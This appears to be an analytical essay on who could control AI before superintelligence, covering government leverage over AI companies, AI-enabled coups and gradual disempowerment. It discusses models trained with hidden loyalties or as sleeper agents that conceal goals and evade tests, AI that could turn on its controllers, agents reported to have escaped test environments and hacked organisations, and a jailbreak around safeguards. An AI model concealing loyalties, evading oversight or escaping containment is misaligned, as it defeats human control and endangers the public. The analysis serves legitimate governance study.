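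One developer would be left without close rivals only if its acceleration lasted well beyond the time rivals needed to start their own, or if it had so many more chips that they fell further behind even after starting. It would also have to keep its weights secure and its best models private. Governments could change the outcome in either direction, by forcing companies to share a model or by merging their projects.

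The leading companies are close enough that their order could change before any acceleration begins. One that moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to research could overtake the others, and outsiders might still think it was in second or third place until it released a model.

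## How governments gain a hold over AI companies

Private companies train the leading AI models, but governments can influence those companies in at least five ways. A government can buy a company's AI and set terms for its use, compel the company to supply it, find out what the company knows, block a model, or own part of the business. How each method affects who holds power before superintelligence depends on whether it leaves fewer people able to direct the most capable systems, and on who could check those people.

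### The Pentagon's terms

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

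Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the military was using the model.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

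Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

The designation put far more than the $200 million at stake. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government that buys from thousands of companies can therefore put far more pressure on an AI company than its own AI budget would suggest, provided the courts let it make its suppliers choose between doing business with the government and with that AI company.

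The government didn't behave as if it feared sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo that justified the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

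### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation was not justified under the law Hegseth had cited, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The court added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

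On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the appeals case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

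Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivering it, but it shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority held that this training could count as manipulation even if Anthropic's intentions were good. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

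Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulation" alongside acts such as sabotage, and she read the term as covering only deceptive, subversive conduct, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the administration had urged the full court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is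 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while the California court's injunction blocks the other designation.

### Who sets the limits on use

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop other companies from accepting them. OpenAI made a deal that allows "all lawful purposes". According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, the contract rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen part of that limit without asking OpenAI.

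Supporters of the government think this is how it should be. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't plan properly around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic case, since voters can replace a president but not Amodei. Hegseth made this case when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do.

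An "all lawful uses" clause protects people only as well as the law does. Anthropic worried that Congress hadn't yet dealt with the surveillance AI makes possible. Until Congress does, the clause leaves most of the decision to the executive branch. It also prevents the company's executives from refusing a lawful use.

Courts can still rule against a government, but they are slow. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited more than five months for the California court's final judgment. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, that wait would span as much progress as now takes more than four years.

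The Pentagon's bargaining position also depended on having several good suppliers. In a March interview, Michael complained that the Pentagon had become "dependent on this one provider". As long as the leading companies are only two or three months apart, officials who dislike one company's terms can switch to another. If one company pulled far ahead, excluding it would hurt the government more, and officials would have a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

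### Blocking a model

The United States has no general licensing system for frontier models. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies take part voluntarily. Ten days later, the administration went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

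*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same trick worked on models that had been on sale for months. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't reliably determine users' nationalities. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining export restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

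National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive to Anthropic as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so export law can restrict at least part of a company's internal deployment. The full scope of that law is unsettled because export rules were written for goods and files that cross a border, while people abroad can use a model whose weights stay on an American server.

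A government veto can spread power, because both the developer and the state must then approve a model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and transparent process set out in law. It objected that the June directive came without a specific explanation. Hoefer warns that one-off decisions like this can become a set of rules before the public can comment on them.

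VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Judges and legislators can't easily review these decisions if they don't know about them. Officials who can block a model can also choose who gets it early, as they did with Mythos 5 in June.

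Another weakness of a ban on release is that the company can keep using the model to develop its successor, unless the ban also covers internal use. The company might even widen its lead, because rivals couldn't train their own models on its outputs.

### The NSA and the codebreaking research

In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication secret. The agency also wanted any later work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

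VandeHei also reported that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough compute, though they hadn't done so. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused.

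The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December doesn't settle this either. The companies confirmed that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models. But they announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

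This episode is the clearest example so far of how information helps a state. The NSA could warn the public to upgrade its encryption before anyone was known to have broken it. But officials learned of the danger because the companies chose to run the tests and report the results. Officials would be in a much weaker position if a company hid a discovery, or if its AI made one that no employee understood.

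Keeping such findings within a small group makes sense because publishing the method would help attackers. But secrecy also means that very few people would know about a capability that might let its owner read other people's communications. Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA, mostly behind closed doors. VandeHei describes the agency as the only one with the staff and technical skill to test the top models in this way, so legislators who doubted its judgement would have few independent experts to consult.

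The intelligence agencies' role is also growing in other ways. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its other members include Emil Michael, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Days before the announcement, AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The task force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and will review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

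### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million.

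Nobody yet knows whether these powers cover the systems that matter most for an intelligence explosion. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers say the Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

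The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent that attacked a real company's servers was being tested in those conditions. The AI companies could answer that they never meant to run a real-world test, and that an accident doesn't count as one.

If the exemption covers internal systems, the Commission will be able to regulate the model that Europeans buy but not the better one its developer is using to build the next model. The Commission's strongest sanction, blocking a model, deprives the developer of European customers but doesn't stop it from training in the United States.

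The European Commission can object to what an AI company does, but it can't tell the company what to build. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, so its powers are easier to check than an unpublished letter from the US government, though probably slower to use.

### China's hold over its developers

The Chinese state has broad formal powers over its AI companies, but outsiders know little about how it uses those powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Under rules from 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

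The Chinese state also invests in AI companies. A national fund backs several open-weight developers, and in 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and a large AI developer. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, so even a very small shareholding can bring considerable influence.

China's leading developers still compete with one another, and the government hasn't merged them into one project. Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can't get them back. But if the leadership decided to direct a company's research, few people could stop it. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company in Anthropic's position would have little hope of winning a lawsuit.

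### Shares in the companies

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Kalash, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, 2026). The government already owns part of the chip maker Intel. Officials have also held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company.

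A 5% shareholder can't normally direct a company, and Kalash worries more that officials who profit from a company may be less willing to investigate it, break it up or make it pay for the harm it causes. A company might therefore see giving the government 5% as a low price for political protection.

Kalash would put the shares in a public fund with little or no voting power, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The state would share in the profits, perhaps paying them out to citizens as Alaska does with oil income, but control of the models would stay where it is now. Without that separation, the same officials could be a company's owner, customer and regulator at once.

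A 50% stake with full voting rights would let the government block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, including the election of directors it disliked.

### The argument over public ownership

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies would probably join through contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, rather than have soldiers occupy their laboratories. He argued that superintelligence would be too important to national security to leave to a start-up, and that a government at least has a constitution, courts and an established chain of command.

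Futurism reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

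By Kalash's definition, governments have already begun to gain a hold over AI companies, through subsidies, government contracts, export controls and security vetoes. The events of 2026 fit that description better than they fit Aschenbrenner's forecast. US officials can exclude a company, hold back its models and ask it to stop a line of research, but they don't run its training.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the companies outright, without paying for them. He calls this a question of sovereignty, because a handful of very rich people control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but American law makes such a seizure difficult. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing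 the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act's powers also belong to the president, so using it would put the companies under the administration that tried to punish Anthropic for its criticism.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, points out that no government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, and that AI developers themselves compare their technology to nuclear weapons. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits the idea is outlandish. One of his readers objected that nuclear control depends on scarce material and visible factories, whereas AI models are easy to copy. Finished models are, but training a new one takes chips that can't be copied so easily. A bigger obstacle to the sale is the US government, which treated access by foreign nationals as an export in June and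 would be unlikely to let a foreign government take the weights.

Adam Thierer argues against all of this for the R Street Institute. He says that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that a state with a share in AI would have to pick which companies to support and which technologies to develop. He counts small stakes and profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation and rejects them too. He would rather deal with any problems AI causes through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

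| Arrangement | Who could direct the systems | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Government project (Aschenbrenner) | One chain of command under the president | Congress and the courts, as far as secrecy allows |
| Seizure (Ackerman) | Managers answerable to the government of the day | Courts and voters |
| Sale of Anthropic to the EU (Daalder) | EU institutions for Anthropic; OpenAI and Google as now | The European Parliament, EU courts and member states |
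| Passive public stake (Kalash) | Company executives, as now | Regulators kept separate from the fund |
| Private competition (Thierer) | Executives of several companies | Rivals, customers, courts and general laws |

A single national project would reduce the number of independent decision-makers the most. Today, an executive who wants to misuse a frontier model faces rivals with models nearly as good. Merging the companies would remove that check, and the people running the project could also command the police and the army, which raises the danger of officials using AI against their own citizens. Daalder's plan would increase the number of decision-makers by adding a government that answers to different voters and leaving the other developers in place.

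Aschenbrenner relies on public institutions to restrain whoever controls superintelligence, and Thierer mainly on competition. A fast intelligence explosion would weaken both restraints, so the choice between public and private ownership would affect who ends up in control more than it would in a slower transition.

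## How control of AI could become control of a country

Courts and voters can restrain a president or a chief executive only if other people act on their decisions. Officials have to apply a ruling, police officers have to enforce it, and soldiers have to refuse orders to march on parliament. If AI replaced these people, that restraint might disappear, and a small group could then use AI to seize the state. Even without a plot, most people could lose political power if governments and companies stopped needing them.

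### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers can disobey an order, civil servants can resign or talk to journalists, and workers can strike. Large projects need many people. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads a project of that size has to convince people that it is good, or at least acceptable.

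The same dependence may help explain why many states came to treat their people better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. On this view, governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Ideas and protest movements surely mattered too, but protest is more effective when the government needs the people protesting.

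People who stage a coup, an illegal seizure of power over a state, need cooperation too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of how military coups succeed. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win. A small part of an army can therefore take power if the rest believes the coup is certain to succeed. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and military coups are very rare. Taking power is easier than keeping it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with it.

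An elected leader can instead remove the checks on presidential power one at a time, which political scientists call an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. The leader needs friendly judges, legislators and officials, and has to keep giving them reasons to cooperate.

### How AI could take the place of supporters

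Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses top experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots. No such AI exists yet. If it did, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed one person.

A president might openly use AI to take control of a country. Suppose the government buys autonomous weapons during a military crisis, and the president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow presidential orders. The developer trains them to obey both the president and the law, but never settles which takes priority. Davidson thinks existing US law might permit a robot army that simply obeyed the president, because the Constitution's framers didn't anticipate robots, though he believes such an army would violate their intent. If he is right, a contract for "all lawful uses", like the one the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, wouldn't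 rule out such an army.

Obedient AI is convenient for any president or chief executive, including one who isn't planning a coup. A company might also reject extra ethical limits on its internal systems because they slow down the work. So the means of seizing power could be in place before anyone had decided to use them.

An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve its institution. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company best placed to arrange this, once AI does most of the company's research and few employees are left to notice. That AI could then build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into AI that the armed forces use. Researchers have already made "sleeper agent" models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and AI research isn't fully automated.

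A group with far better AI than anyone else might not need AI inside the government. It could use its own to outmanoeuvre political opponents, break into military systems or design new weapons. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow. Fewer companies may be able to keep up at the frontier, and fewer people within each company may have unrestricted use of its best models. Executives could demand unrestricted use to make themselves more productive, and officials could demand it for national security.

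Today's arms manufacturers don't try to overthrow the governments that buy their weapons. Davidson explains that soldiers loyal to the state operate the weapons, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire to seize power. Fully autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers. And if one AI developer pulled far ahead of the others, its systems might design most of the new weapons, so it might not need to conspire with other companies.

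| Route | Who is best placed | What it needs | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI | Head of state, senior commanders | Autonomous systems throughout the army or government that put one person's orders first | Legislators, courts, suppliers and the public can see it happening |
| Hidden loyalty | Head of a leading AI company | AI that does most AI research, and a loyalty that outside tests miss | Later tests, reviewers in the armed forces, AI from other suppliers |
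| Exclusive access | Company executives, senior officials | A large lead in strategy, hacking or weapons research | Rivals with similar AI, and the time it takes to build anything physical |

### What could stop a seizure

A company chief who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI model would face serious technical problems. Today's models have erratic personalities, and training leaves records. If an old copy survived, someone might discover the loyalty years later with a better test. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different equipment, and he doesn't know whether one company's model could put them all under one person's control. Military reviewers already look for foreign spies and might catch a domestic plot the same way.

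A president could demand loyal AI openly rather than secretly, but this would give opponents time to organise, and suppliers could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Robots would also have to do most of the work soldiers do now. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but making robots that match people at every physical task would still take significant technical progress. Davidson thinks more limited drones could be enough in some circumstances, though the regular army might then take back control unless the president or another source of legitimacy stopped it.

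Competition between AI developers should make a seizure of power harder. If two companies train their models separately, each company's AI can check the other's AI for hidden loyalties. The armed forces could let one company's system operate a robot and let the other company's system shut it down. Davidson thinks two companies are enough to get much of this benefit. This check would weaken if one company pulled far ahead or a government merged them. It also does less to stop a president, who can buy from every company and choose the most compliant.

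Parts of a government can also block one another. Congress controls spending, courts can rule an order illegal, and procurement officials can refuse to approve an AI system. These people will be most useful before the government automates their work. Forethought is especially worried about AI replacing staff in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

AI might refuse to take part in a coup. Developers could train it to obey the law and report suspicious orders, and it might resist a powerful leader better than a frightened official would. Davidson thinks a society that automated its institutions this way could become much safer from coups than any democracy today. If so, the risk depends mostly on whose orders AI follows when it takes over the work of these institutions.

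It is hard to decide what obeying the law means in a crisis. Two authorities may each insist that the other is acting illegally, and generals may not trust a weapon that makes its own legal judgements. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raises the opposite worry, that AI that obeys the law could make a state too stable. The United States began as an illegal breakaway from Britain, and Filan thinks it is sometimes healthy for part of a state to break the law and leave. By the time AI runs an army, its training will have disposed it either to stop a secession or to allow it, even if nobody chose which.

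A group that used AI to seize power might lose that power to the AI. Filan argues that if a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, the chief executive should worry that the model is hiding some other aim. Even someone 95% sure that the model was loyal would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing the country to a misaligned AI, and the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives that they would be putting at risk.

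Davidson isn't convinced, because he expects people to be able to train a hidden loyalty before an AI could conceal aims of its own. A million AI researchers can prepare a model far better than the model could prepare itself on the spot, and the company could also keep back some tests that it had never taught the model to pass. He accepts that fear of misalignment might stop a company from quickly deploying its AI in the armed forces, which a plot would probably require. But that fear wouldn't deter plotters who mistakenly trusted a misaligned AI. Their coup could still succeed, and the AI could turn on them later.

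### What the 10% estimate rests on

In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over 30 years. Without AI, he would have put the risk of a coup at around 2%, based on political trends. He expected AI to keep improving quickly, the government to do little to regulate AI companies, and other institutions to struggle to constrain the president.

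On AXRP he gave 10% again, without a time limit, and called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure of two further steps. Someone would have to be willing to do something as extreme as planting a hidden loyalty, before others had put safeguards in place, and the plan would have to work. He gave each step about 40%, and

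0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or 16%, which he treated as roughly the same as 10%. He then remarked that the total might need to be higher, because a company and a president could each attempt it.

Small changes in the guesses change the result a lot. If both steps had a 25% chance, the total would be about 6%, and at 60% each it would be 36%. Past coups don't help much to narrow the range, because they all needed human soldiers. The figure mainly shows that someone who has studied the problem closely thinks AI makes a coup several times more likely.

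He is more worried about countries where one leader already has most of the power, such as China and Russia. There, AI could replace the officials and officers whose support the leader still needs.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a conspiracy. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, governments adopt it because it is more efficient, and each decision seems reasonable. But the economy and the state have served people partly because both depended on them. As AI reduces that dependence, the pressure to keep serving people weakens.

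Taxes are the clearest case. Most governments depend on taxing their citizens' incomes, which gives them a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and productive. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments get most of their money from sources such as oil. These governments can depend less on their citizens and use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal.

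*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the output of AI models, uses the same comparison but exaggerates it by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. The Gulf states give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which is probably a closer parallel to a rich, automated country. Norway, a counterexample, was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes can still answer to them, at least if strong institutions come first.

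Officials are another link between a state and its people. Written rules can't cover every case, so the officials who apply them use judgement, and may make exceptions or object. Soldiers and police officers also come from the population they police, and a government that treats that population badly enough risks losing the support of its own forces. AI could take over the work of officials, soldiers and police. It could also help the authorities predict protests and stop them before they grow.

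### How far labour's share could fall

Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Economists call this labour's share, and it is a rough guide to how much the economy depends on people's work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models how AI could reduce it. In the paper's main example, buildings and ordinary machines earn about a third of all income. AI earns 20.6% of what is left, and workers earn the rest:

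labour's share = (1 − 0.333) × (1 − 0.206) ≈ 53%.

Adding more AI lowers labour's share of output only if AI can easily replace workers, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1. The paper's figures imply an elasticity of 2. A 10% increase in AI then raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.4%, so labour's share falls from 53% to roughly 52.5%.

By the same equations, a hundredfold increase in AI, with no change in the number of workers or other machines, would reduce labour's share to about 19% but raise wages by about 40%. The paper doesn't consider nearly so large an increase, and the equations may not hold over such a range. Workers could therefore be better off than ever while the economy depended on them much less.

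Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people might live well but have little influence over what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until some couldn't afford necessities. Rising wages wouldn't rule this out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

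### From less bargaining power to less political power

A strike works because an employer loses money when people stop working. If AI can do the work, the employer loses little. General strikes against a government and threats by skilled people to leave the country would lose force for the same reason. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as losing the leverage that people in developed economies have from being essential to creating wealth. They could still vote, but they would have much less economic power to back up their votes.

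Hadshar worries most about this loss of leverage combined with other changes. Concentrated wealth makes it easier to buy political influence, and people may find it harder to organise if they don't understand what is happening. AI could change things faster than the public can follow, and companies could train AI advisers, deliberately or by accident, to favour the companies' interests.

Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented story. By 2032, AI companies provide most US federal tax revenue, and a council of officials and company executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between two of the companies. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause the economy to collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. All the council's AI runs on one company's technology and subtly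 favours that company, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. All of this happens without anyone cancelling an election or breaking into a government building.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier consider how AI could upset the balance between a state and its society. They build on the "narrow corridor" theory of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives where state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. A state that becomes too strong is a "Despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to govern is an "Absent Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 as an example of the first and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of the second.

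Bullock, Hammond and Krier think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give a government far better surveillance and remove human judgement from its agencies, or it could spread so quickly to companies and other private groups that the government could no longer govern them. Having both risks makes the problem harder to fix, because a government that took on new powers to restrain AI companies might protect the public from them but leave it more exposed to the government itself.

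### Would redistribution be enough?

Before they lose their bargaining power, people could use their votes to claim a share of what AI earns. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedy for this disempowerment is political, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects the price of labour to fall towards zero, and has suggested taxing capital and giving citizens a direct share of ownership. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects people to remain useful for a while but not indefinitely, and thinks a basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

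A fall in labour's share of income doesn't have to make people poor. If that share fell to 19%, a 50% tax on the other 81%, paid out to the public, would bring the public's total to about 60% of income. That is slightly more than workers' share today in the same model, and the economy would be much larger. This calculation ignores other taxes and any effect on investment.

Redistribution may not preserve most people's power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that pays most people's income has leverage over them, while they no longer have much over the government. Shares in AI companies might be safer than a monthly payment, because the government would have to confiscate property to take them away, but owners would still need independent courts to protect their shares.

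Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. That is a hopeful example, but governments in those countries still depend on younger people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they can't safely abandon elections. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when almost no one is needed for any of those things. *Position* concludes that countries should pass taxes on AI early, while governments still have a reason to care what their citizens want.

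### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts much of this argument but disagrees about the outcome. He points out that AI doesn't own anything by default. If workers stop earning wages and AI earns none, all income would go to people who own capital. Power would then concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials, rather than being lost by humanity as a whole.

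He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose control by accident if their AI was truthful and did what they wanted. The AI would warn them, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a response. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

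Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would leave leaders little choice, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a country may fear the same about its rivals. This argument seems more convincing for ordinary companies, which face many competitors, than for the few governments and developers at the frontier. It is also stronger if AI is slightly misaligned, as Davidson grants. Both sides expect most people to lose influence, so the disagreement makes little practical difference to them.

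### Cheap AI and slow adoption

AI could also make ordinary people more powerful. If companies keep competing for customers, Hadshar notes, people will have access to better and better models, which could narrow the gap between those with expert advice and those without. For example, a tenant could challenge an eviction without paying a lawyer, and a small campaign group could check a government's budget line by line. AI could help governments collect and combine the views of millions of citizens, and Davidson suggests that everyone might have an AI that represents their political interests.

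AI advisers would help people see what was happening and organise in time. But a few companies would run most of the AI, and good advice can't replace bargaining power. A worker with an excellent AI negotiator still has little to negotiate with if the employer doesn't need workers. Open-weight models reduce dependence on those companies, but most people don't have the hardware to run the largest ones.

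Labour's share might also fall slowly, because businesses take years to reorganise. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* doubts that this will delay the adoption of AI as long as it delayed computers. A company that bought computers also had to hire technicians and train its staff, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and do the training. The essay considers regulation a much stronger reason to expect a delay. Voters worried about their jobs could therefore gain time by supporting rules that require a person in certain roles, though those rules would have to survive competition from places without them.

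*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like the one by Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption looks doubtful, because AI companies depend on electricity, building permits and public order, and millions of people who had lost their jobs could disrupt all three. The disruption might slow AI progress, but it could also give a government an excuse for emergency powers. Forethought lists job losses and political turmoil among the things that make coups more likely.

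### How much time each route needs

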